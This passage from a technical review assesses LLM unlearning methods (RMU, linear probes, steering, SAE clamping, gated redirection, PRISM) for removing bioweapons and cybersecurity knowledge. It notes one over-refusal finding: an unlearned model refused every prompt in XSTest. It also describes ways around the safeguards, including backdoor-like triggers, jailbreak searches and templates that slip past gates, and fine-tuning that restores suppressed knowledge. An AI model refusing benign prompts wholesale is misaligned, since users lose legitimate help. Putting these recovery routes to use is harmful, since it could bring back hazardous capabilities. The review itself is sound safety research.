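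CUT caused similar damage when it was used to unlearn harmless subjects. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr-7B lowered its score on those subjects from 56.7% to 22.9%, but also lowered its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Physics was easier to separate from mathematics, which lost only about one point while physics fell from 38.8% to 22.2%.

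Some of the damage probably comes from the choice of texts. The Wikitext retain set does little to protect knowledge of ordinary virology, and *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) points out that the forget set of biology papers contains a lot of benign text. RMU applies the same loss to every token in those papers, whether it belongs to a dangerous finding or a routine description of a virus.

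Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads inside Llama-3.1-8B. They used three sets of text: the forget set, related text that the model should keep, and Wikitext. For each set, they estimated how much unlearning altered the sensitivity of the model's predictions to small changes in its weights. RMU altered it by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the related text and 0.24% on Wikitext, and the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget set and about 100 on the related text, but stayed the same on Wikitext. These figures average biology and cybersecurity. They suggest that RMU separates technical text in the two fields from encyclopedia articles fairly well, but separates dangerous from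 harmless technical text poorly.

Even one hazardous-sounding term can cause the disruption. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a phrase associated with the forget set, such as the name of a virus. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better with the new option, presumably because it was easy to rule out. After RMU, the same change cut accuracy by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across MMLU, to near the level of guessing.

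Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. RMU trains the model to link words from the forget set with the random target vector, so those words disrupt the model wherever they occur. Dang and colleagues argue that such methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge". To reduce the disruption, they add a little random noise to the activations on the retain set during training. This makes the model less sensitive to stray words from the forget set, but is not meant to erase more of the knowledge.

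### The 122 withheld questions

The backdoor account also affects how to interpret Li and colleagues' test on the 122 withheld biology questions. Zephyr-7B's scores on those questions roughly matched its WMDP-Bio scores both before and after RMU.

The private and public scores matched before unlearning, which supports using WMDP-Bio as a proxy, but the comparison is fairly rough. With 122 questions, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a real difference of several points could go unnoticed.

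The match after unlearning is less informative. RMU disrupts the model on almost anything that resembles the forget set, so scores should fall on any set of questions about dangerous viruses. Scores also fell on introductory virology questions, which are not hazardous. The result shows that unlearning reached questions that Li and colleagues never published, which matters because a method that only suppressed the answers to known test questions would be useless. But it does not show whether the model lost the facts or became unable to process the questions.

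### The four-way linear probe

Li and colleagues recognised that multiple-choice scores could not show whether the knowledge had been removed, so they trained linear probes to predict the correct letter from the unlearned model's activations. A four-way linear probe has a weight vector and a bias for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and predicts the letter with the highest score. They trained probes at every layer of the models on half of the WMDP-Bio questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated the procedure for cybersecurity.

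The probes scored only slightly better than guessing in both subjects and at every model size. Li and colleagues infer that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", but alters the model enough that it cannot recall it. They also tested the unlearned Yi-34B with an automated search for jailbreaks, using one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned model still produced gibberish.

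Jailbreak attempts and linear probes are sensible checks for a model that users can reach only through a company's server, since knowledge that neither recovers is of little immediate use to those users. But the probes are weak evidence about whether the knowledge is gone.

### What the original model would score

A probe's score on the unlearned model is hard to interpret without the score of the same kind of probe on the original model. If a probe also did poorly on the original, which answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, a low score after unlearning would not show whether unlearning had removed the knowledge.

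RMU changes only layer ℓ and the two layers before it, so activations in earlier layers are identical in the original and unlearned models, and a probe on them must get the same score for both. Where the probes failed at these earlier layers, they would also have failed on a model with all its hazardous knowledge intact, probably because the model has not yet computed which option is correct.

A language model chooses a letter by multiplying its final-layer activation by a weight vector for each letter and picking the highest result. (It rescales the activation first, but this doesn't change which letter wins.) The model's answer is therefore the output of a four-way linear classifier. In the original Zephyr-7B, this classifier is right 63.7% of the time, a benchmark that a linear probe at the final layer could in principle match. In the unlearned model, the same classifier is right 31.2%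 of the time, so a new probe adds to the multiple-choice test only by checking whether the answer has moved to other directions in the activation.

The probes may not have had enough data to find the weapons-related knowledge. Half of WMDP-Bio is only about 636 questions, and a probe on Zephyr-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations can easily fit chance patterns in so few.

In a simplified case with two possible answers and equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions, if the best possible linear probe were right 84% of the time, a difference-of-means probe built from 636 examples would be right only about 64% of the time. The loss should be less severe with real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions, but four answers leave only about 159 examples for each letter. A stronger test would need more questions, or a probe that first reduces the number of dimensions.

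The test half is also small, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a score of 28% would be compatible with guessing. "Slightly better than random" could therefore mean that a little of the knowledge is readable or that none is.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* repeated the set-up on Zephyr-7B and included RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. Probe accuracy was low at every layer after RMU, but the probes still found some knowledge after RepNoise, particularly in cybersecurity, so the set-up can detect some remaining knowledge. However, the RepNoise model still answered 37.7% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, against 29.7% in biology. Because the probes did best where the model could still answer, this result doesn't show that they can find knowledge that a model holds but does not express.

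The right target may also be higher than 25%. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained linear probes on image-recognition models, including unlearned models, the original, and a model retrained as a baseline. Several unlearned models never gave the forgotten class as an answer, but linear probes could still recover it well. After unlearning with SCRUB, a probe identified the forgotten class 46.0% of the time, close to the result for the retrained model. Features that a model learned for other purposes can be enough to identify a class. Similarly, a probe on a language model that had never seen hazardous papers might still score a little above 25%, because general biology helps with some of the questions.

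### Knowledge in the weights

Even a perfect linear probe would read only the activations a model computes while processing a question, but the facts are stored in the weights. For an activation to encode the letter of the correct answer, the model has to parse the question, retrieve the relevant fact and compare it with the four options. If RMU disrupts the first step, no later activation encodes the letter, and the probe fails even if the weights still contain the fact.

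RMU updates only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so the MLPs in the other 29 are unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise says that the mechanism of two related methods "may not be true erasure".

The method in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* is a useful comparison because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier screens each prompt, and if the prompt looks hazardous, the system adds random noise to its token embeddings before the model processes them. With this method, Zephyr-7B scores 24.7% on WMDP-Bio and keeps its full MMLU score of 58.9%. Although the weights still contain all the knowledge, a linear probe on activations from the corrupted prompts would probably fail as well, since the model no longer receives a legible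 question.

RMU changes the model's weights, and Li and colleagues call the alteration substantial. Ataee and Triantafillou measured a large change on the forget set, but they treat such changes as evidence that the model is different, not as proof that the knowledge is gone. A model can change a great deal by learning to produce noise whenever certain words appear in its input.

RMU may also leave information in the activations that a linear probe has trouble detecting. Training never brings the forget loss to zero, so the activation for a hazardous token is the shared vector cu plus a remainder that depends on the text. A linear probe can cancel the shared vector by adjusting b. But the remainder may be small, and researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe on few examples, which makes it harder for the probe to use small differences. The remainder could also hold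 the answer in a nonlinear form.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a proxy for how accessible information is in an activation. By that standard, Li and colleagues showed that after RMU the correct letter is not easily accessible to a linear probe trained on a few hundred questions. This result is consistent with their stronger claim that the information is more than superficially hidden, but doesn't establish it. Later evidence mostly goes against interpreting the result as removal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that decoders trained on hidden states can recover knowledge that unlearned models no longer express, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore such knowledge.

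## Steering Gemma-2-2B away from a bioweapons direction

Li and colleagues used probes only to check a model after unlearning. Castaing's master's thesis, *Deleting Biological Weapons Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), used a probe to guide the intervention itself. Castaing looked for a bioweapons direction in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, then steered against the direction or ablated it. No other published experiment seems to test this approach so directly. Castaing concludes that the method is not robust enough for frontier models, and most of its problems would also arise in larger models.

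### The experiment

The probe learned to distinguish the WMDP-Bio questions, which served as the harmful prompts, from harmless prompts written by Gemini 2.5, a much larger Google model. Castaing had no systematic way to make the harmless prompts cover the range of things people ask. The probe read activations at the point where a layer's MLP adds its output to the residual stream.

Castaing subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction while the model ran, choosing the layer and strength by hand, and also tried ablating the direction at a single layer, because ablating it at every layer did unnecessary damage. Castaing switched off the model's refusals during measurement, since a refusal can look like missing knowledge. The procedure takes about 20 minutes on one L4 GPU, a modest data-centre chip, and costs less than a dollar.

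Under strong steering, the model's answers to WMDP-Bio became almost random, but its replies to open questions also got worse. Some drifted into marketing language or everyday comparisons, and stronger steering made them incoherent. Replies about biological weapons broke down at slightly weaker steering than replies on other subjects, but the difference was too small to be useful. Ablation changed the replies very little.

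Castaing also ran the method on small Qwen models from Alibaba, where it was less reliable. On one of them, probes did little better than guessing at every layer except the last five, where their accuracy was above 90%.

Only some of these findings come with numbers:

| Finding | Evidence in the thesis |
|---|---|
| Near-random WMDP-Bio answers under strong steering | Stated in words, with no score in the text |
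| Damage to coherence and general knowledge | Sample replies, no MMLU score |
| Little effect from ablation | Comparison of replies |
| Steering works better at layer 16 than at layer 25 | Comparison of replies |
| Less reliable results on Qwen | Comparison of replies, and probe accuracy described in words |
| Probe accuracy at each layer of Gemma-2-2B | Figures from 38 prompts |
| 100% probe accuracy at layer 16 | One figure, with no number of test prompts |

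### A near-random score can be too low

Without an MMLU score, we can't tell how much of the drop on WMDP-Bio came from general damage to the model, but the WMDP-Bio questions themselves suggest a lot of it did.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that someone who knew no biology could answer 42% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly by always picking the longest option. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. Farrell and colleagues took 172 questions that an earlier Gemma model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. When they showed the model only the options, without the question, it still answered 39 of them correctly in every order.

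A model that had lost only its biology knowledge could still use these clues, and should score somewhat above 25%. A model whose score falls to 25% has probably also lost some of its ability to handle multiple-choice questions. This applies to any unlearning method that reaches 25%, but it's a bigger problem for Castaing, whose sample replies already show general damage.

It would help to know how often the steered model answered with each letter. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to the earlier Gemma model, that model answered "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Such a large skew suggests its answers often did not depend on the question.

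### A layer scan with 38 prompts

To find a good layer, Castaing trained a probe at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. This was a quick test on only 38 prompts, so an accuracy of 0.6842 means 26 correct answers and 0.9737 means 37. The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples.

| Layers | Correct out of 38 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3–6 | 26 | 68.4% | 53–81% |
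| 1, 2 | 27 | 71.1% | 55–83% |
| 7–10, 12–16, 18, 23 | 33 | 86.8% | 73–94% |
| 11 | 34 | 89.5% | 76–96% |
| 17 | 36 | 94.7% | 83–99% |
| 19–22, 24 | 37 | 97.4% | 87–99.5% |
| 25 | 38 | 100% | 91–100% |

Castaing infers that knowledge of biological weapons is in the model's late layers, particularly from layer 19 onwards, but warns that the scan cannot support strong claims about any one layer. The probes clearly did better at the last layer than at the first few, but the difference between the middle and late layers is much less certain.

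If Castaing used the same 38 prompts for the probes at layers 16 and 25, the two probes disagreed on five, and the layer 25 probe was right on all five. Two equally good probes that disagreed five times would split 5–0 in favor of one or the other one time in 16, so the result falls short of the usual 1-in-20 threshold for significance. Layer 25 also had the best score of 26 layers, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. When Castaing trained on the full set of prompts, the layer 16 probe reached 100% as well.

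The low scores are also hard to interpret because Castaing does not say how many of the 38 prompts were harmful. If 26 of them had the same label, a probe that always predicted that label would score 68.4%, which is the score at five of the first seven layers.

Even a poor probe should separate technical biology questions from general prompts, because the words are so different. The probe may have scored low because it read only the last token of each prompt, and early layers have moved little information there from the other tokens. This explanation is less plausible for the Qwen model, where the probes failed at almost every layer. Castaing suggests that Gemma and Qwen represent concepts in fundamentally different ways, but a problem with the probe's training seems at least as likely.

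### Why 100% accuracy proves little

Castaing calls the 100% accuracy at layer 16 "too good to be true" and suspects overfitting, meaning that the probe fitted chance patterns in its training prompts. The thesis compares about 1,200 WMDP examples with "hundreds" of dimensions, but Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, according to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Overfitting is therefore much easier than Castaing supposed.

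Suppose we label N prompts at random with +1 or −1 and look for a probe that reproduces the labels exactly:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, N

This gives N equations in 2,305 unknowns (the 2,304 entries of w, and b). If N is at most 2,305 and no exact linear dependence among the activations prevents it, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. A probe can then separate the training prompts perfectly even if the labels are meaningless.

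The same thing happens in two dimensions, where there are three unknowns. A straight line can separate three points in any way, provided they don't all lie on one line. With four points, it can produce 14 of the 16 possible labelings. In the other two, each class occupies opposite corners of a square, the crossed pattern that LEACE also failed on.

Castaing does not give the number of harmless prompts. If it equaled the number of harmful ones, the total would be 2,546, slightly more than 2,305. But a classifier only has to put each point on the correct side, which is easier than solving the equations exactly. A linear classifier in 2,304 dimensions can separate 4,610 randomly labeled points about half the time and 2,546 points almost always, according to a formula Thomas Cover published in 1965.

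Castaing describes the 100% as testing accuracy. Overfitting would explain a perfect score on the training prompts, but it normally lowers a probe's accuracy on prompts it has not seen. If Castaing kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts, something else must explain the score.

The most likely explanation is that the two sets of prompts differ in many ways besides danger. The WMDP-Bio questions read like an exam and use many technical terms. Gemini wrote the harmless prompts, which were not specifically about biology. A probe could separate the two sets by style, vocabulary or general subject. Held-out prompts from the same two sources would differ in the same ways, so the probe would pass a test on them without detecting anything about weapons.

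*False Sense of Security* (2025) examines why probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise. Its materials include instructions for changing a text's phrasing and sentence structure while keeping its meaning. Castaing's probe could be tested similarly by rewriting harmful and harmless prompts in a common style.

An even better comparison would use harmless biology questions in the same multiple-choice format, such as those in MMLU. Castaing also suspects that harmless biology prompts would isolate the dangerous knowledge better. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control would not show which difference between the prompts the probe has found, because it measures how easily a probe can memorise labels.

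Steering was tested on the same WMDP-Bio questions that were used to train the probe. This overlap is less serious than training a model on the answers, because the probe's labels only marked whether a prompt was harmful, not which answer was correct. But the probe may have fitted the wording of these questions, so steering might have less effect on new questions about the same subjects. Castaing acknowledges that training on WMDP "overfits on the benchmark".

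If the direction represents the exam format, steering could make the model worse at exam questions in general, because it subtracts the same vector on every prompt. The model's history and geography scores would then fall along with its WMDP-Bio score.

### The best layer for reading was not the best for steering

Steering reduced the model's knowledge more at layer 16 than at layer 25, although layer 25 had done better in the scan. Castaing therefore advises researchers to trust the model's output over the probe's accuracy.

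The architecture gives a simple reason to expect this. Layer 25 is the last layer, so no later layer can react to the steering. The model's score for the letter A is u·h, where u is A's weight vector. If we subtract αr at the last layer, the score becomes

u·(h − αr) = u·h − α(u·r)

The second term is the same for every question, so steering at the last layer gives each letter a fixed bonus or penalty. If the steering is strong enough, the model always picks the letter with the largest bonus and scores about 25%, with no change to how it retrieves facts. When the steering is applied at layer 16, nine more layers process the steered activation, so it can affect what the model retrieves.

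Other researchers have mostly intervened at much earlier layers. Farrell and colleagues used layer 3 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) compared every layer of four small models on TOFU, a benchmark that tests the removal of some of the facts a model has learned about fictional authors. Results varied a lot between layers, but the best layers followed no consistent pattern across models.

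Measuring the effect of steering is a better way to choose the layer. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) does this for cybersecurity by steering at six layers of a Gemma model and comparing the model's scores on the WMDP questions. The researcher then has to report the final result on different questions, because the best layer's score on the original ones may partly reflect luck.

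### Zeroing a feature and reversing it

Castaing suggests that ablation did little because the probe found a reasonable direction but "not a good magnitude". This can't be right, because ablation deletes the entire component along the direction, regardless of the magnitude of the probe's weights.

A better explanation is that ablation leaves the activation within its usual range. If harmful prompts have readings around 3 and harmless ones around −3, ablation moves every reading to 0, which later layers can probably handle. Subtracting 20 moves the readings to about −17 and −23, far outside their normal range. Steering can therefore disrupt the model even when the direction has little to do with the hazardous knowledge.

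Farrell and colleagues saw the same difference in 2024 with sparse autoencoders. These have a large dictionary of features, about 16,000 in this case, and approximate each activation with only a few of them:

h ≈ d + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here d is a constant vector, v₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The autoencoder detects each feature much as a linear probe does, but it learns them without labels, by reconstructing the activations from as few features as possible. Researchers then pick features that are often active on hazardous text and rarely active on other text.

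Farrell and colleagues fixed the strength of a chosen feature at −c whenever it was active. This changes the activation to

h′ = h − (f + c)v

With c = 0, the formula zeroes the feature, which is similar to ablation. With a large c, it also steers against the feature's direction, but only on tokens where the feature is active.

One of the features responded to text about evolution and adaptation. On a question that the model answered correctly with over 99% confidence, setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and setting it to −5 barely changed the probabilities. Between −10 and −15, the model's confidence in the correct answer began to fall, and by about −20 it was over 99% confident in a wrong answer. The feature's activation never went above about 11 on the sampled biology text, so setting it to zero changes it by at most about 11, while setting it to −20 changes it by up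 to about 31.

The model became confident in something false, whereas a model that had only lost the relevant fact should have become unsure. Farrell and colleagues suggest that their intervention may replace the old information instead of destroying it. It may also change how the model interprets the question.

They also tested whether a feature's direction matters by keeping the original feature as the trigger but steering along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. This worked much worse in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, so the direction seemed to matter there. In the earlier Gemma model, random directions worked just as well, as they do in RMU. Castaing does not report a comparison with random directions, so we can't tell which result applies to the probe.

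Castaing prefers probes partly because they take less compute, and says that training sparse autoencoders for every layer takes more compute than training the language model. This seems unlikely. Farrell and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 120 million tokens, while Google trained the underlying model on about 3 trillion, according to *Gemma 2*. Autoencoders for all 18 layers would need less than a thousandth as many tokens as the model. Probes still take much less compute than autoencoders, whose features need labels before people can interpret them.

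### Intervening only on some prompts

Farrell and colleagues used 10 to 20 features at once to lower WMDP-Bio scores about as much as RMU did, but their method hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more. Later methods reduced this damage by intervening more selectively.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato et al., 2025) added a gate, a rule for whether to intervene on a prompt. The gate measures the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active. If that share is higher than on 95% of Wikitext passages, the method sets all the chosen features to a large negative value throughout the prompt. Otherwise, it does not intervene.

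In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used biology features only as a trigger. When one was active, their strongest method changed a single other feature that was not about biology, and the model's WMDP-Bio score still fell almost to 25%.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the model to weaken the chosen features on hazardous text while keeping its activations on ordinary biology close to the originals. This changes the weights, so it still works without running the autoencoder.

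The table compares the methods on versions of Gemma-2-2B. The first two rows come from tests by Muhamed and colleagues, who used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order, so its scores start at 100%.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, no gate | 100 → 59.2 | 100 → 99.0 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, with gate | 100 → 29.6 | 100 → 99.3 |
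| Khoriaty and colleagues | 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | 55.3 → 29.7 | 46.3 → 46.3 |

The first three rows use selected MMLU subjects and the last uses the whole test, but all four methods did far less damage than Castaing's sample replies suggest steering did. Ashuach and colleagues also used half of the WMDP questions to choose their settings and the other half for the final scores, which avoids one weakness of Castaing's test. On high-school and college biology, their method lowered the model's score from 55.3% to 54.5%, while RMU lowered it to 48.8%.

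### Gated activation redirection

Gates also work without an autoencoder. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) built one in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, using a small separate model that turns a text into a vector representing its topic. They sort the forget set into clusters by topic and record the language model's average activation for each cluster. When a prompt's topic vector is close enough to the centre of one or more clusters, the method steers the language model away from those clusters. The model runs unchanged on all other prompts.

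Let p be the average activation of the matching clusters, and m the average activation on the retain set. The method first removes the part of p that lies along m, so that steering interferes less with ordinary text:

v = p − [(p·m) / (m·m)] m

It then scales v to the typical length of an activation, subtracts a multiple α of it, and restores the original length of h:

h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

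For example, if p = (2, 2) and m = (0, 1), removing the part of p along m leaves (2, 0). If activations typically have length 5, scaling gives v = (5, 0). For an activation h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and α = 0.6, subtracting 0.6v gives (0, 4), and stretching this back to length 5 gives (0, 5). The activation has rotated away from the forget set's direction without changing length. Restoring the length matters because unusually long or short activations can disrupt later layers.

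On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU scored 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU. With 1,987 questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so 26.47% is compatible with guessing. Turani and colleagues did not report results for biology, and they chose the layer and strength by running one evaluation for each combination, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

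The gate probably explains most of the high MMLU score. On TOFU, Turani and colleagues removed the gate and steered on every prompt. This cut a small Llama model's utility score, which measures how well it answers questions it should still know, from 0.60 to 0.00. Castaing also steered on every prompt, which could explain much of the damage to coherence.

But a gate makes it harder to learn anything about the direction. If the gate identifies hazardous prompts correctly, almost any disruption applied to those prompts will lower the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score. The method in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* did this with random noise. To show that a direction contains the knowledge, researchers would have to compare it with random directions using the same gate.

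A gate can also miss prompts, which the original model then answers. On TOFU, Turani and colleagues' gate caught 86% of questions about the forgotten authors, and 74% when they wrapped the questions in common jailbreak templates. They recommend the method only for models whose weights stay private, since the forgotten content remains in the weights.

### One direction or many

Castaing interprets the results in two conflicting ways. In the abstract, Castaing concludes that "biological weapons knowledge has a one-dimensional subspace", and that the probe found it but also picked up some general knowledge because the training prompts were poor. In the discussion, Castaing says instead that virology involves many concepts, so "there may not be a one-dimensional subspace". WMDP-Bio has questions on both the history of weapons programmes and laboratory research, which require very different knowledge.

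The probe's success doesn't distinguish between them, because a probe with two labels always produces one direction, however complicated the difference between the two sets of prompts. The near-random score under strong steering is also weak evidence, since pushing activations far enough along any of many directions would damage the model.

The ablation result is more informative. If the knowledge lay along the probe's direction, deleting that component should have lowered the WMDP-Bio score and left most other abilities intact. Instead, the model often retained knowledge of subjects such as virology. This is evidence against the one-dimensional interpretation, but it isn't decisive, because Castaing ablated only one layer and later layers may have recovered the information. The probe may also have found the wrong direction because of the differences in format.

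Other experiments suggest that several directions are involved. LOCUS lowered WMDP accuracy much further with eight directions than with one. Farrell and colleagues found that a single feature affected only some of the WMDP-Bio questions, and that using several features together could remove knowledge of several topics.

Hatua and colleagues weakened between 50 and 500 features at a time, the most specific ones almost to zero. This made four small models worse at predicting text about the authors they were supposed to forget, and usually did less harm to text about other authors. So weakening enough features towards zero can have an effect, even though zeroing one did nothing in Farrell and colleagues' example. In the largest model, a finer division into features made it easier to target the right text. The harm to the forgotten text was about three times the harm to the other text with a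 dictionary of 4,000 features, and six times with 64,000.

Castaing's second interpretation fits the evidence better. Knowledge of hazardous biology is probably too varied for one direction to encode, but one direction may well indicate that a prompt is about hazardous biology, which could make it useful in a gate.

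## Fine-tuning a model to satisfy a fixed probe

Unlike gates and steering, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains a probe on the original model, freezes the probe, and then fine-tunes the model until the probe gives the desired output on the forget set.

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) developed a method of this kind, PRISM (Probe-guided Iterative Smoothness Minimization), and tested it on WMDP-Bio. *Beyond Forgetting* takes the simpler approach of moving activations along a probe's direction.

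### How PRISM works

PRISM first trains a probe to distinguish forget-set activations from harmless ones, using activations from a single layer averaged over the tokens of each text. The probe is a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 ReLU units, and an output score for each of the two classes.

For WMDP, the forget set consisted of paraphrased WMDP-Bio questions and answers and harmful prompts from two general collections. The harmless texts were answers to WMDP questions from a Mixtral model that had already gone through RMU, plus ordinary instructions and replies. Using those answers is sensible because it gives both classes some text on the same subjects. But different models wrote the two sets of answers, so the probe could partly rely on differences in style.

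To harden the probe, Yan and colleagues also train it on slightly altered activations. For each activation z, they compute the gradient g of the probe's loss, which shows how the loss responds to each coordinate. They then move every coordinate by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

z′ = z + ε × sign(g)

If the loss is nearly linear around z, no other change within the same limit on each coordinate raises the loss more. For example, if a linear probe has weights (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the worst change for a harmful text subtracts 0.1 from the first coordinate and adds 0.1 to the second, which lowers the probe's score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Yan and colleagues set ε to only 0.01, but across 4,096 dimensions this moves the activation by a total distance of 0.64. Training on both the original and the changed activations pushes the probe's boundary away from the examples, so a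 jailbreak that shifts the activation slightly should not change the classification.

They then freeze the probe and fine-tune the language model on the forget set with two losses:

probe loss = −log p(harmless | h)

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log[P(x) / P₀(x)])

The probe loss is 0.69 when the probe gives the activation h a 50% chance of being harmless, and 0.01 when it gives 99%. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) is an older unlearning method. It compares the probability P(x) that the model gives to a forget-set text with the original model's probability P₀(x), and pushes P(x) down, less forcefully as the text becomes less likely. The constant β controls how quickly the push weakens. PRISM adds the two losses, with a weight of at most 0.05 on the probe loss in the WMDP runs:

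forget loss ℓ = NPO loss + γ × probe loss

### Smoothing the weights

To make relearning harder, PRISM minimises the highest forget loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ, which is roughly the loss at θ plus a penalty on its slope:

max of ℓ(θ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ≈ ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

For a model with one weight and the loss θ², the loss at θ = 3 is 9 and the slope is 6. With ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, while the true maximum loss within 0.1 of θ is 3.1² = 9.61. Penalising the slope favours weights where small changes have little effect on the forget loss. Someone who fine-tunes the model to restore the knowledge would have to move the weights further.

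PRISM also tries to stop unlearning from damaging other abilities. If g_f is the gradient of the smoothed forget loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss, it deletes the part of g_f that lies along g_r:

g_f′ = g_f − [(g_f·g_r) / (g_r·g_r)] g_r

With g_f = (3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0), this leaves (0, 4). A small enough step along the remaining gradient barely changes the retain loss. This protects the model's behaviour on texts in the retain set, but not necessarily on anything else.

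### PRISM's results on WMDP-Bio

The table gives percentage scores before and after PRISM. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.9 → 25.1 | 41.8 → 26.2 | 57.2 → 54.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 → 32.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 71.9 → 54.6 |

Llama-2-7B's WMDP-Bio score fell to the level of guessing (25%), and its MMLU score nearly did too. Of its points above that level, it lost almost all on WMDP-Bio and 93% on MMLU. Ministral-8B lost 76% on WMDP-Bio and 65% on MMLU. The unlearning was therefore barely selective, and the low WMDP-Bio scores are weak evidence that biology knowledge in particular is gone.

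Llama-2-7B could still complete ordinary passages, so it wasn't producing noise. One possible explanation is that the forget set consisted of paraphrased exam questions and their answers, and training a model to give these low probability may make it worse at exam questions on any subject. The paraphrases also make the WMDP-Bio test easier to pass, because they are versions of benchmark questions. Li and colleagues had used research papers as the forget set instead.

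Yan and colleagues rank PRISM first among eight methods on WMDP, but their combined score favors it. The score rescales each result between the worst and the best of the methods compared, and it averages MMLU with HellaSwag, which hides much of the loss on Llama-2-7B. On that model, PRISM beat a version of NPO with extra training on the retain set by only 0.521 to 0.519. The NPO model scored higher on both WMDP-Bio (35.6%) and MMLU (32.1%). The WMDP comparison leaves out RMU, which had lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only about one point.

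PRISM made Llama-2-7B somewhat harder to jailbreak. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the original model and never on the unlearned one. Jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns still succeeded 19.6% of the time, down from 24.2%, and those that supply the start of a harmful answer succeeded 29.3% of the time, down from 38.2%. The unlearned model also refused every prompt in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, while the original refused 87.8%. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to NPO.

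### What the probe contributed

Yan and colleagues tested relearning on MUSE rather than WMDP. MUSE is an unlearning benchmark whose forget sets are the Harry Potter books and a collection of BBC news articles. It scores from 0 to 100 how well a model answers questions about the texts and how closely it can continue their passages word for word.

On the books, PRISM cut the question score from 45.9 to 0 and the word-for-word score from 99.7 to 0. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on samples from the forget set, both were still below 1. After 100 steps, the question score was back to 33.0, or 72% of its original value, while the word-for-word score was only 6.8. On the news articles, PRISM cut the question score only from 63.9 to 45.5. It cut the word-for-word score from 58.3 to 0, but 100 steps of fine-tuning brought that score back to 56.0.

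This quick return suggests suppression. To be more certain, we would need to know how much a model that had never read the texts would learn in the same 100 steps.

To find out what each part of PRISM does, Yan and colleagues repeated the test on the books with one part removed at a time. The table's last column shows scores, taken before any relearning, on knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The original model scored 69.4.

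| Version | Question score after unlearning | Question score after 100 steps | Word-for-word score after 100 steps | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| No probe | 0 | 41.0 | 11.1 | 36.5 |
| No weight smoothing | 0 | 32.3 | 16.7 | 45.6 |
| No gradient projection | 0 | 29.1 | 15.7 | 32.6 |

The model reached a question score of 0 without the probe, so the initial forgetting does not depend on it. The probe seems to improve retention of other knowledge and add some resistance to relearning.

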